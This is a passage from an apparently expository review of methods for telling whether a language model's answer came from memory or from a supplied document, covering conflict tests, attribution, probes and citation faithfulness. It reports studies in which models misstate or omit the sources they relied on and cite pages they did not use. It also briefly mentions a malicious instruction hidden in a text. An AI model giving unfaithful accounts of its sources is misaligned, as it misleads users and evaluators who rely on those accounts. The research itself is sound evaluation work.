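| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |

The results fit the third prediction best. When told to use only the document, all five models did so almost every time. But the instruction to use their own knowledge also included a warning that the document might contain errors, which may explain part of the difference. The warning may also help explain why GPT-5.5 did so much better here than GPT-5.2 did in Sun and colleagues' test, although the documents and questions differed too.

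The results also fit the second prediction fairly well. Jeripity Venkata used Wikipedia page views to estimate how well a model was likely to know a fact. After giving its own answer, Claude followed the document on 95.3% of the questions about the least-viewed subjects and 71.7% of those about the most-viewed. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and Llama showed similar drops, while Gemini's rate hardly changed. The lower overall rates when models answered first are harder to interpret, because the earlier answer was in the context window and the model may have repeated it for consistency without recalling the fact from its weights again. About a quarter of DeepSeek's replies gave neither answer, which also affects its rate.

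The experiment didn't test the first prediction, because every document was a single assertive sentence. Jeripity Venkata bases that prediction on the difference between Longpre and colleagues' results and Xie and colleagues' results, but those studies also used different models. Xie and colleagues' own comparison of swapped names with fluent paragraphs supports the prediction better.

Without a document, Claude answered only 52% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.5 62%, so the near-perfect rates in the first column don't mean that models abandon nearly everything they know. But lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain those rates, since Claude also followed the document on 98.7% of the questions about the most-viewed subjects.

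One result suggests a limit to Kortukov and colleagues' findings. When the prompt included Llama's earlier answer, the model followed the false document on 83.0% of the questions it had originally got wrong, but only 56.6% of those it had got right. If wrong answers are often little more than guesses, a test that uses only questions the models got wrong will make them look more likely to update than they are on facts they know well. The other four models showed little or no such gap.

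### Frontier models on facts they know

In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test of prior knowledge. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open models on specialist multiple-choice questions in health, economics and psychology. Of 150 questions, they kept the 86 that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time with no document. Another model then wrote documents supporting a plausible wrong option, in the style of a social media post, an encyclopedia entry or a scientific article.

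In the multiple-choice test, which used the encyclopedia versions, the models usually chose the document's answer. GPT-5.4 and Claude kept their own answer most often. On FaithEval, an older benchmark with more obviously false documents, the models mostly resisted the documents. Together with Sun and colleagues' findings, these results suggest that a conflict test with absurd documents will underestimate how much a model relies on the text it receives.

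Only about a third of replies pointed out the conflict. Those that did were much more likely to keep the model's original answer. Gemini and the open models mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the answer shown to the user. An evaluator therefore can't conclude that a model lacked conflicting knowledge just because it adopted a document's claim without comment.

The researchers also put the documents into realistic requests, such as drafting a public leaflet. Nearly all replies flagged the conflict for the least plausible documents, compared with about a quarter for the most plausible. Models occasionally flagged a conflict even when the document was based on the correct answer, so evaluators need true documents as a comparison. The models themselves rated the documents' plausibility, and experts might have rated them differently.

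### What a preference under conflict can tell an evaluator

A conflict test identifies the source of an answer only when the sources disagree. Suppose a model follows the document in 95% of conflicts. That doesn't mean 95% of its ordinary answers come from documents, because the model may behave differently when document and memory agree. A contradiction may lead it to treat the document as less reliable or to start comparing the document with what it knows.

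The preference also depends on training. *Trustworthy Alignment of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that rewards a model for giving the document's answer and penalises it for giving its original one. Longpre and colleagues added passages with swapped names to their training data, and the memorization ratio on the training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. A company's new model with a lower ratio than its old one may therefore know just as much but follow documents more often.

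An operator can have a similar effect without retraining the model. If the system prompt tells an assistant to treat uploaded files as authoritative, the assistant may follow false files almost every time, and an evaluator who can't see that instruction might conclude that the model's knowledge is weak. Neither Luo and colleagues nor Jeripity Venkata used a system prompt, so their figures may not hold for the Claude or Gemini apps.

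### Running the test on a product

An outside evaluator can't alter a product's weights or its search index, but can usually upload files. To test an assistant with the Opera House question and others like it, the evaluator could take these steps:

1. Turn off search and memory, and ask each question about five times in new chats with no file. Keep the questions that the assistant answers correctly every time. Leave out facts that the hidden context may contain, such as the name of the US president.
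2. Write three files for each question, similar in length and style. One gives a plausible wrong answer, one gives the right answer, and one is about something else. The file with the wrong answer shouldn't mention the right one or contain clues to it.
3. Put an invented detail in each file, such as the name of a caretaker. After the main question, ask about this detail to check that the assistant can read the file.
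4. Upload each file in a new chat and ask the question in neutral words. In separate chats, ask for the answer "according to the file" and "from your own knowledge".
5. Repeat each combination several times. Count how often the assistant gives the original answer, the file's answer, both, something else or no answer, and how often it points out the conflict.

The unrelated file is needed because even an irrelevant document can make a model abandon its answer. Xie and colleagues had already removed the questions on which ChatGPT's belief seemed weak, but when they gave it a single irrelevant passage, it gave its original answer only 9.8% of the time and chose "uncertain" 72.0% of the time.

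Comparing answers across the different wordings helps show which source the assistant is using. Suppose it answers 1971 to the neutral question and to "according to the file", but 1973 to "from your own knowledge". Then it can use either source and follows the file by default. If it answers 1971 to every wording, the file has displaced its answer even when the evaluator asked for the assistant's own knowledge. The assistant hasn't lost the fact, since it answered 1973 in every run without a file.

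If the evaluator can't turn search off, the assistant may find a web page that gives 1973, and that answer would no longer be evidence that the assistant was relying on its weights. Search results can also disagree. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2024) found that the top ten Google results gave conflicting answers to about 25% of unambiguous factual questions.

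To study conflicts between memory and search, the evaluator could use facts that changed after the model's cutoff, like those in Kale's test of current questions. Old pages stay online, so the evaluator needs to check the log for retrieved pages that contain the old answer. If every retrieved page contained only the new answer and the assistant still gave the old one, the old answer probably came from the weights. The results may differ from those with uploaded files, because an assistant may rely more on a file from its user than on a web page.

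## Finding the source when memory and document agree

Suppose a user uploads a guidebook to France and asks an assistant for the country's capital. The guidebook says Paris, the model learned the same fact in training, and the assistant answers "Paris". The answer doesn't show which source produced it. Changing the guidebook to say Lyon would create a knowledge conflict, and the model may behave differently in a conflict than when the two sources agree.

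Researchers have tried two ways to find an answer's source when the model's memory and the document agree. They delete parts of the document and measure how the answer's probability changes, or they examine the numbers the model computes while it answers.

### Deleting parts of the document

Context attribution means finding which parts of the supplied text caused an answer. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, describe a method that does this as follows:

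1. Record the model's answer and split the document into sentences.
2. Make at least 32 shortened copies of the document, each time keeping or deleting every sentence at random.
3. For each copy, measure the probability *p* that the model would give its original answer.
4. Convert each probability to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so they suit a linear model better than probabilities do.
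5. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences are present. Each sentence's coefficient is its score.

An answer usually depends on only a few sentences, so the fitting method sets most coefficients to zero. That is why 32 copies were enough for one document of 98 sentences. Scoring an answer this way still takes about 32 times as much computation as producing it.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small open models. Deleting the sentences it ranked highest lowered the answer's probability more than deleting those ranked highest by rival methods. When the researchers hid a malicious instruction in the text, ContextCite gave the instruction its highest score more than 95% of the time. The method is therefore good at finding text that an answer depends on.

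### Why the score shrinks when the model knows the answer

Suppose a document contains one sentence saying that the Sydney Opera House opened in 1973. If no other sentence affects the answer, that sentence's score is roughly the log-odds of "1973" with the sentence minus the log-odds without it.

| | Probability with the sentence | Probability without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that never learned the year | 0.95 | 0.02 | 2.9 − (−3.9) = 6.8 |
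| Model that learned it in training | 0.95 | 0.90 | 2.9 − 2.2 = 0.7 |

Both models give the same answer from the same document, but the score is about ten times smaller for the model that already knew the year. A sentence about the building's café would score about zero for either model. A low score can therefore mean that a sentence is irrelevant or that the model already knew the information in it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a supporting sentence can score low for the second reason.

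The score of 0.7 shows that the second model could usually have answered without the sentence. It doesn't show which source the model used when it had both, just as deleting the line about Trump from Claude's system prompt doesn't show which source Claude used when it had both.

Repetition within a document causes a similar problem. Suppose the first model reads a document that gives the year in two sentences, and "1973" stays 95% probable unless both are deleted. Random deletion removes both about a quarter of the time, so a linear fit gives each a score of about 3.4. The fitted model then wrongly predicts that deleting one sentence would lower the probability to about 77%. An evaluator can catch this error by leaving a few of the shortened copies out of the fit and checking the predictions against them. Knowledge in the weights has the same effect as another copy of the sentence, but the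 evaluator can't delete it.

A statement can also get a low score because it follows from an earlier part of the answer. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the age follows from the birth year. ContextCite may then find no source for the age, even though the birth year came from the document. This could be a particular problem with models that write out their reasoning, since the fact may first appear in the reasoning.

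### Testing whether deletion can separate the sources

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, studied this problem by controlling what three open models had learned. They trained the models further on a collection of cybersecurity documents. They then wrote a reference text for each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, combining three passages from those documents with three from a collection left out of the training.

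The researchers applied ContextCite and three other attribution methods to these texts. None of the methods was designed to label a passage as familiar or new, so the researchers converted the scores into labels, broadly by treating a passage with a low score as something the model already knew. The best result was 52% of labels correct, compared with 50% for guessing. Moving the threshold between low and high scores didn't help.

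That is strong evidence against using these scores to separate the sources, but the test was very hard. Trinh and colleagues kept only questions that the retrained model could answer without any text and the original model could not, so deleting a passage from the left-out collection might have changed the answer as little as deleting a familiar one. The labels also record where a passage came from, not whether the model used it.

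The comparison of each model before and after the extra training is easier to interpret. The reference texts stayed the same, but the scores from ContextCite and two other methods generally fell after training. The ranking of the passages also changed, with agreement between the two versions of a model at only 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. An attribution score therefore depends on both the document and the model, so an evaluator can't reuse it for the next version of the model.

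### Hidden states and probes

A language model processes text in a series of layers, typically a few dozen. At each layer, it represents every token by a list of numbers called a hidden state, which has about 4,000 entries in a small open model. Each layer adds to the previous layer's result, and the last layer's hidden states determine the probabilities for the next token. If reading an answer in a document and recalling it from memory leave different patterns in the hidden states, an evaluator could tell which the model did even when the answers are identical.

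A probe is a small classifier trained to find such a pattern. The researcher collects hidden states from cases where the source is known and fits a weight for each number. For a new hidden state *h*, a simple linear probe then calculates

*P*(memory) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *h* + *b*))

where *w* is the list of weights, *w* · *h* is the sum of each number times its weight, and *b* is a constant. The difficulty is finding training cases where the source is known.

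Earlier researchers used knowledge conflicts because the model's answer then shows which source it relied on. In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) trained probes on Llama 3 8B's activations just before it began to answer. The probes detected whether the document conflicted with the model's knowledge with about 90% accuracy, performing best at around the 14th layer. Probes that predicted which source the model would rely on worked best slightly later, at around the 16th. The model's later layers also showed different patterns depending on which source it relied on. These results suggest that the model contains information about the source before it starts to answer.

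*ParamMute* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) went beyond prediction by changing the model's activity. It studied the feed-forward parts of each layer, which many researchers think store most of a model's facts. Some of these parts in the middle and later layers were more active when the model's answer contradicted an accurate document. Suppressing them made those answers less probable, which is evidence that they help produce them. However, the model had originally given both the contradictory answers and the comparison answers closed-book, without seeing a document. The extra activity might therefore reflect error or disagreement as well as memory.

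A probe trained on conflicts between memory and document has a similar weakness. It may learn how the model resolves a disagreement, which doesn't help identify the source of an answer when the guidebook and the model's memory both give Paris.

### AttriWiki and training without conflicts

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, built a dataset called AttriWiki in which only one source can supply each answer. They started with 20,000 Wikipedia pages and selected up to three names from each passage. For each name, they asked the model three differently worded questions without showing it the passage. If the model gave the name even once, they counted it as known.

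They then edited each passage according to whether the model could supply the name from memory. For example, if the model could name the river that runs through Paris, they would remove every mention of the Seine from the passage and end the prompt with words such as "The river that runs through Paris is called", so that the model had to recall the name. If the model couldn't name a river in some small town, they would leave that name in the passage for the model to read. They removed an unrelated name from these passages, so that a probe couldn't identify the memory cases just by detecting that something was missing.

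This gave between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The probes combined hidden states from all layers. On new examples, the best one scored 0.96 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that counts both classes equally. Guessing would score about 0.5. Probes that used the model's state as it began to answer scored slightly lower, mostly between 0.91 and 0.93.

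Some of this accuracy may come from the wording of the passages. Classifiers given only the text, without hidden states, scored 0.65 to 0.68. Well-known names tend to appear in different kinds of passages from obscure ones. Some labels may also be wrong, since a model can recognise names it can't recall, and those names would be labelled unknown.

The probes also worked on other question sets without retraining. They correctly identified the source for 92% to over 99% of SQuAD questions, where the passage contains the answer and the model couldn't answer without it. On WebQuestions, which has no passages, they were right at least 95% of the time. A classifier that only detected whether there was a passage would also do well on these two sets. Brink and colleagues therefore paired questions that the model could answer from memory with irrelevant passages. The probe still classified 92% of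 the answers as coming from memory.

The model made more errors when the probe indicated that it had used the wrong source. Relying on an irrelevant passage instead of memory raised the error rate by up to about 70%, and relying on memory when the model needed the passage raised it by about 30%. These figures depend on the probe having identified the source correctly. Even when the model used the right source, it could still answer wrongly by misreading the passage or misremembering a fact.

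### What the probe detects when both sources are available

When the model could answer a question from either memory or the passage, the AttriWiki probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the passage. Brink and colleagues conclude that models overwhelmingly use the passage in such cases. The result shows that the probe isn't just detecting whether a fact is stored in the weights. But the researchers had no independent way to check the source of these answers, and the probe's training data included no examples where both sources could supply the answer.

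The probe may be detecting whether the answer appears in the text rather than whether the model used it. In AttriWiki, the name was always in the passage when the model had to read it and never there when the model had to recall it. To test for this shortcut, the researchers placed the right answer in unrelated text. The linear probe's score dropped to 0.724, and a more complex probe's dropped to 0.541, close to guessing. The linear probe therefore detects more than the presence of the answer, but it is much less reliable when the answer is present and the model doesn't use it. When memory and document agree, an evaluator can't assume that a label of "document" is correct.

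*Cited but Unused* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It tested signals for separating memorised claims from claims that depended on the document. For five of the six models, the signals measured with the document present were no better than chance. The paper's explanation is that the supporting passage makes both kinds of claim look alike, because the model's confidence is already high for memorised claims and the passage raises it for the rest.

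The useful information came from running the model without the document. Under that condition, it produced the same value for 33% to 84% of the memorised claims, depending on the model, but for only 10% to 60% of the others. These results may be compatible with AttriWiki's high scores, because AttriWiki removed the answer from the passage in its memory cases, while *Cited but Unused* dealt with the harder situation in which a supporting passage is present in both kinds of case.

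A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) gave models false claims such as "the grass is purple", either as definite facts or as unverified rumours. They found a direction in the hidden states that separated the two wordings. Swapping the models' values along this direction between matching prompts reproduced 30% to 68% of the wording's effect on which source the models followed, so the models did use the information in this task.

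In another test, with facts about countries and US states, the direction learned on one task could be read almost perfectly in the other, but changing it had little effect. Changing the hidden states at any single layer shifted the model's choice of source by less than 0.04, while changing the wording shifted it by 0.45 to 0.49. A high probe score is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on what the probe has found. To show that it does, a researcher has to change the hidden states and see whether the answer changes.

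The answer may also have no single source. If the weights and the guidebook both raise the probability of "Paris", the answer depends on both to some degree. A probe that must choose between "memory" and "document" can't show that both contributed.

### Comparing hidden states with and without the document

Yu and colleagues compare how the model processes a request with and without the document. They call the method Computational Reality Monitoring, after research on how people distinguish things they saw from things they imagined. At each chosen layer, they record the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and calculate

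*s* = (*h*ᶜ − *h*⁰) · *v*

where *h*ᶜ is the hidden state with the document, *h*⁰ is the hidden state without it, and *v* is a direction. They choose the direction along which the differences vary most across 100 sample passages. If a hidden state had just two numbers, (3, 1) with the document and (1, 2) without it, the difference would be (2, −1). With a direction of (0.8, 0.6), the score would be 1.6 − 0.6 = 1. A simple classifier then combines the scores from about 10 to 23 layers, along with a few measures of how the output changes.

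The classifier predicts whether the document was in the model's training data. The researchers tested it on nine versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen using 250 short Wikipedia passages. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen training passage above a randomly chosen passage that wasn't in the training data. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The classifier scored between 0.71 and 0.95, depending on the model. Baselines that used only the probability the model assigned to the passage's text scored 0.55 to 0.60.

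Much of this advantage seems to come from access to hidden states. A classifier that used the hidden state of the passage alone scored 0.72 to 0.83. Comparing the two conditions scored 0.05 to 0.18 higher than this for the Mistral and Qwen models, but 0.05 to 0.10 lower for the two Llama models.

Even a classifier that perfectly identified which documents were in the training data would not show whether memory produced an answer. A model doesn't necessarily recall a document it was trained on, and it can recall a fact that also appears in a document it never saw. For example, if a guidebook published yesterday lists Paris as the capital of France, the classifier would label the guidebook as absent from the training data, but the model could still recall the fact from memory. Yu and colleagues stress that their method finds average differences between groups of documents and can't establish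 the source of any single answer.

### What the method may be detecting

The method may not actually detect training data. Yu and colleagues treated Wikipedia text from before March 2017 as training data and text from after February 2018 as unseen. But they tested models from 2024, which may well have been trained on many of the later passages. The classifier may partly be separating older text from newer text.

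Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) found that this is easy to do with the same dataset. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, they trained a classifier on the words in the passages, without using any language model. It caught 94.7% of the supposed training passages while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. On BookMIA, a set of book extracts, a similar classifier had an AUC of 0.914. Yu and colleagues reported 0.84 to 0.97 on BookMIA as evidence that their method generalises, but these scores are hard to interpret if the words alone are mostly enough to tell the two groups of passages apart.

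On another dataset, MIMIR, the method's AUC fell to between 0.49 and 0.55. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the two groups of passages coming from different collections, which is not very convincing, since passages from different collections should usually be easier to tell apart. MIMIR may instead lack the differences in wording or date that helped the classifier elsewhere.

The researchers ruled out some simpler explanations. When they compared passages on similar topics, the AUC changed by less than 0.06, and when they shuffled the labels, it fell to about 0.5. But passages on the same topic can come from different years. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that nobody can measure how well such a test works without unseen text drawn from the same distribution as the training text. Outsiders rarely have such text for a commercial model.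 A better test would use an open model whose developer randomly set aside some of the data before training.

### Who can use these methods

Probes and Computational Reality Monitoring need the model's hidden states, which researchers can record if they run an open model. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could do the same for their own models, but users and outside evaluators see only the text. The experiments here mostly used short prompts and open models with 7 to 32 billion weights, so their results may not hold for a leading assistant with a long system prompt and several pages of search results.

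Outside evaluators also can't train a probe on an open model and apply it to a closed one. Brink and colleagues had to build a separate dataset and probe for each model, and they warn that an updated model may need new ones. Their probes work best when the answer is a name and are less suited to a long explanation with no single word or phrase to examine.

ContextCite needs answer probabilities but not hidden states. An evaluator of a consumer app would have to estimate those probabilities by repeating the question. Testing 32 shortened copies of a file in 20 new chats each would take 640 chats, and small effects would still be hard to see. Effects are likely to be small when the model already knows the answer. The evaluator also can't delete sentences from the hidden context or from search results.

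A company that runs its own assistant could use a probe to flag answers for checking. Brink and colleagues give the example of Air Canada, which was held liable after its chatbot told a customer about a refund rule that didn't exist. If a probe had flagged the answer as possibly coming from the weights, the airline could have checked it against its written policy. A false alarm would do little harm in this case, but an evaluator who publishes a claim about an answer's source needs much stronger evidence.

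Outside evaluators of closed products can still run closed-book and conflict tests. They can also ask the assistant where its answer came from, but they need to test its explanation too.

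## Whether the model's own account of its sources can be trusted

An assistant can account for its sources with a direct statement, or source report, such as "I got this from your guidebook", or with a citation. The model writes both as text, so either may not match what happened when it answered. A tool log can disprove a claim that the assistant ran a search, but not a claim that it relied on a document.

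### How a model produces a source report

Consider two chats in which a model correctly answers that the capital of France is Paris. In the first, it has a document that says so. In the second, its only document is a sentence about snow. When someone asks where the answer came from, the model replies "context" in the first chat and "knowledge" in the second. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, tested three explanations for the difference:

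1. The model looks at the document again and checks whether it contains the answer.
2. The model checks whether the answer fits what it learned in training.
3. The model uses a trace left by the computation that produced the answer.

To separate these, the researchers edited the key-value cache. At each layer, a language model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, and the cache stores them for later use. When the model processes a new token, it uses the keys to find which earlier tokens are relevant and draws information from their values. A token's entries can depend on everything before it, so the question "What is the capital of France?" has different entries after a document about Paris than after a sentence about snow.

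The experiments tested four open models, with 7 to 32 billion weights, on simple facts such as capitals, chemical symbols and book authors. The models' instructions were to use a relevant document even if it contradicted their parametric knowledge, and to answer from that knowledge if there was no relevant document. The researchers edited the cache after the model answered but before asking it about its source.

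In the first experiment, the researchers changed the document after the model had answered. A model that had read "The capital of France is Tokyo" answered "Tokyo". The researchers then deleted the document's entries or replaced them with those of an irrelevant document, keeping the entries for the question and answer. All four models still reported "context" every time, even though they could quote the replacement document. Similarly, when a model had answered "Paris" from memory, adding a document that named Paris as the capital never changed its report from "knowledge" to "context". Looking at the document again therefore can't fully explain the reports.

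In the second experiment, the researchers paired chats that had the same question and answer but different documents. When they copied the cache entries for the question and answer from one chat into the other, the report always changed to match the chat the entries came from. For example, a model whose only document was about snow reported "context" after the copy. This counts against the second explanation too, because "Paris" fits the model's knowledge equally well in both chats. Copying entries between chats with the same kind of document changed nothing. With longer Wikipedia paragraphs, 97.2% to 100% of reports followed the copied entries.

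This is strong evidence that source reports depend on a trace of the earlier computation. In the two smaller models, Afendulev and colleagues also reversed 98.9% to 100% of reports by shifting the stored values in a direction they had calculated from other kinds of fact. Random shifts of the same size reversed at most 1.1%. When they applied the calculated shift while the model was still answering, the answer itself changed in 51% to 85% of cases, depending on the model and direction, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The trace therefore seems connected to how the model chooses between its sources.

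### What the trace may record

Afendulev and colleagues leave open whether the trace records which source the model used or only that the document contained the answer. In the first Paris chat, the model could have recalled the capital from its weights without using the document. If the trace records only what was available, the model would report "context" anyway, and the report wouldn't help an evaluator find the cause of the answer.

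The experiments also don't show how accurate source reports are in general. The researchers excluded runs with an unexpected answer or report so they could attribute any later change to their edits. In most conditions, 92% to 100% of runs passed this filter. For the smallest model with irrelevant documents, only 81% to 82% did, mainly because it refused to answer. The high pass rates suggest that models usually give the expected report on simple questions. But when the document named Paris, the expected report was "context", and the researchers had no independent evidence that the model had used the document. They also asked about the source in only one wording.

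A model's reports of its sources may become less reliable as a conversation goes on. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models identified sources almost perfectly when tested on one item at a time. After a delay, they did better on items from outside than on items they had produced themselves. Evaluators should therefore ask for a source report right after the answer.

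### How often direct statements are right

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, measured how accurately models report the information they used. They gave models trivia questions along with a user's suggested answer, and told them to end each reply with a line naming any supplied information they had relied on. They also asked each question four more times without the suggestion. A suggestion counted as influential if the model adopted it but gave the same answer at most once without it. It counted as non-influential if the model didn't adopt it, or gave the same answer at least three times without it. They left out cases in between.

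The study scored the statements by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of influential suggestions that the model credited and the share of non-influential ones that it didn't. A model that always credits the user, never does, or guesses at random scores 0.50. The eleven leading models in the study scored between 0.50 and 0.66.

Nine of the models tested credited only 1% to 31% of the user suggestions that had influenced their answers. GPT-5 mini credited 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference, so its statements barely helped to identify the influential ones. GPT-5.5 did better, crediting 55% of influential suggestions and 23% of the others. These tests used only suggestions from users, and models may credit documents more often. Without special training, the open model Qwen3-8B scored 0.49 on user suggestions, 0.72 on tool outputs and 0.66 on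 a set of passages arguing for wrong answers.

Some of the errors depend on what "relied on" means. If a model has learned that Paris is the capital of France and the fact also appears in a document it is given, Afendulev and colleagues expect it to report "context". Zhou and colleagues would count this as a false attribution, because the model would have given the same answer without the document, though they acknowledge that information can reinforce an answer without changing it. The omissions are harder to explain this way. If a model gives an answer when it is suggested and rarely gives it otherwise, the suggestion was a cause of the answer in any ordinary sense, yet most of the models' accounts left it out.

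Explaining the standard to the models didn't solve the problem. When the researchers told Qwen3-8B to name a piece of information only if its answer would change without it, the model's score rose from 0.49 to 0.51. With the same instruction, the larger Qwen3-14B's score fell from 0.80 to 0.72. Training worked much better. The researchers took the models' own replies, corrected only the final line to match the removal test, and trained the models on the corrected replies. Four open models then scored 0.85 to 0.90 on user suggestions.

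The training hardly helped when the answer came from a hidden note in the system prompt, perhaps because the training data contained no such notes. Qwen3-8B scored 0.62 before training and 0.63 after, and Qwen3-14B fell from 0.72 to 0.68. An assistant that reports reliably on uploaded files might therefore still present a fact from its system prompt as its own knowledge.

An evaluator can similarly check a consumer app's source reports by comparing them with the results of the uploaded-file test described earlier. The result would apply only to files, because accuracy about one kind of source may not carry over to another. When Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on user suggestions alone, its reports on suggestions improved, but its score on tool outputs fell from 0.72 to 0.53.

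### Citations that are correct but unfaithful

A model can cite a page that supports its claim even if the page had no influence on the claim. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the page supports the claim, and faithful if the page also helped cause the model to make it.

A model can answer from memory, then find a retrieved page that agrees and cite it. Researchers call this post-rationalization. The citation can still help a user check the claim, but it looks the same as a citation to a page the model actually used to form its answer.

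Wallat and colleagues tested for this behaviour in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. The model first answered questions using five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different passage. The phrase alone is not evidence, so the model had no good reason to cite the altered passage for it.

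When the model was run again and its answer repeated the phrase, it cited the altered passage for the phrase in 12% of cases (116 of 936) if that passage had been chosen at random. The rate was 57% if the model had judged the passage relevant but not cited it, and 55% if it had already cited the passage for something else.

The paper's summary reports that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but this figure comes from passages the researchers altered to attract citations, so it doesn't estimate how many citations are unfaithful in ordinary answers. The model may also have taken the answer from one of the other passages. The test is therefore good evidence that Command R+ sometimes cites a passage because it contains matching words, but weaker evidence that the model answered from memory.

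van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause of such citations inside a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They ran it on simple questions with a relevant or an irrelevant document and copied parts of its internal activity from one run to the other. They then measured whether the model was more likely to write the bracket that opens a citation or the full stop that ends the sentence. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the document and the question mentioned the same name. The model's internal representation of the answer itself was not among the main influences. When the researchers amplified the parts of the model involved in citing, they restored more than 90% of missing citations with little effect on the answers.

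Documents with a matching name are often relevant, so this shortcut can produce many correct citations. But it means that the process that determines whether a model cites a document can run alongside the one that produces the answer. The detailed analysis covered one small model and sentences with the same structure, and larger assistants may work differently.

### How often models cite a page for something they remembered

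*Cited but Unused* tests more directly whether a cited answer came from memory. The researchers gave six open models 800 questions, each with five retrieved passages. When an answer contained a number that also appeared in the passages, usually a year, they changed that number throughout the passages and asked again. As in other conflict tests, they attributed the new number to the passages and the old one to memory. Once, the altered passages gave 1866 for the start of the Seljuk Empire, but the model answered 1037 and cited two of those passages.

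| Model | Claims from memory (%) | Memory claims with a citation | Passage claims with a citation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.2 | 1 of 6 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.5 | 12 of 27 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.3 | 36 of 38 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2 | 35 of 35 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.3 | 50 of 56 | 93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 | 66 of 70 | 98 |

The four models that regularly used citations attached them to remembered claims about as often as to claims from the passages. For these models, a citation is therefore almost no help in telling which source a claim came from.

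The share of claims from memory is less certain, because it depends on how the researchers changed the numbers. Qwen2.5 7B kept its original answer in 4.6% of cases when they moved dates by 2 to 5 years and in 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years, so the rate partly reflects how implausible the new dates were. An earlier version of the test also left the original number in passage titles such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Changing the titles and dropping cases where the question contained the number cut the rate for Qwen2.5 7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

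These rates also apply only when the passages contradict the model. Without any passages, Qwen2.5 7B could produce the original number for 220 of the claims, and it followed the altered passages on 191 of those. If the passages had been accurate, it might have recalled some of those 191 numbers and still cited a passage.

The researchers also tested four automated checkers, which judge whether a text supports a claim. These were little better than chance at telling remembered claims from the others, with an average AUC of 0.53. *Cited but Unused* attributes this to models choosing citations that agree with what they remember. That can't be the whole explanation here, because the altered passages no longer contained the remembered number, and an accurate checker should have detected the mismatch. The checkers seem to have been bad at spotting wrong numbers. In ordinary use, however, the passage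 would often contain the right number, and even a perfect checker would then approve the citation, although the model had answered from memory.

### What support scores measure in chat assistants

Most tests of citations in consumer products measure whether the cited sources support the answer. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) collected 100 fact-checked claims on subjects such as health, climate change and the war in Ukraine. They put each claim to the web versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Qwen Chat, with search turned on. They worded each claim six ways, some as if from a user checking the claim and others as if from a user who believed it.

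The researchers split each answer into short factual statements and searched the cited pages for relevant extracts. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, then judged whether the extracts supported each statement. The groundedness score is the share of statements that the extracts supported. It was 86% for Perplexity, 85% for ChatGPT with GPT-5, 83% for ChatGPT with GPT-4o and 74% for Qwen Chat. When the researchers counted only support from sources they classed as credible, the scores were 81%, 75%, 77% and 72%, in the same order.

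Perplexity's score of 86% doesn't mean that it took 86% of its statements from the cited pages. Many of the claims were old and well documented, so the models may have learned both the claims and their rebuttals in training. The other 14% didn't necessarily come from memory either, since the assistant may have read pages it didn't cite, or the judge may not have seen the supporting part of a page. The score may also be somewhat too high, because the researchers checked any text without its own citation against every page cited in the conversation.

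### Why extra citations may pay off

Users seem to reward citations even when the citations don't support the text. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 12,000 votes in spring 2025 from people who put their own questions to two anonymous models with web search and chose the better answer. It then estimated how features of the answers related to winning, and found that answers with more citations tended to win.

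For about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to check whether each cited page supported its claim. An increase of one unit on the study's normalised scale multiplied the odds of winning by about 1.33 for supporting citations (log-odds coefficient 0.285) and 1.31 for irrelevant ones (0.273). Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Longer answers also won more often and have more room for citations of every kind. Still, the nearly equal coefficients suggest that many voters didn't check the links or didn't mind what they found. A company that trains its assistant on such votes could teach it to add citations whether or not it used the cited pages.

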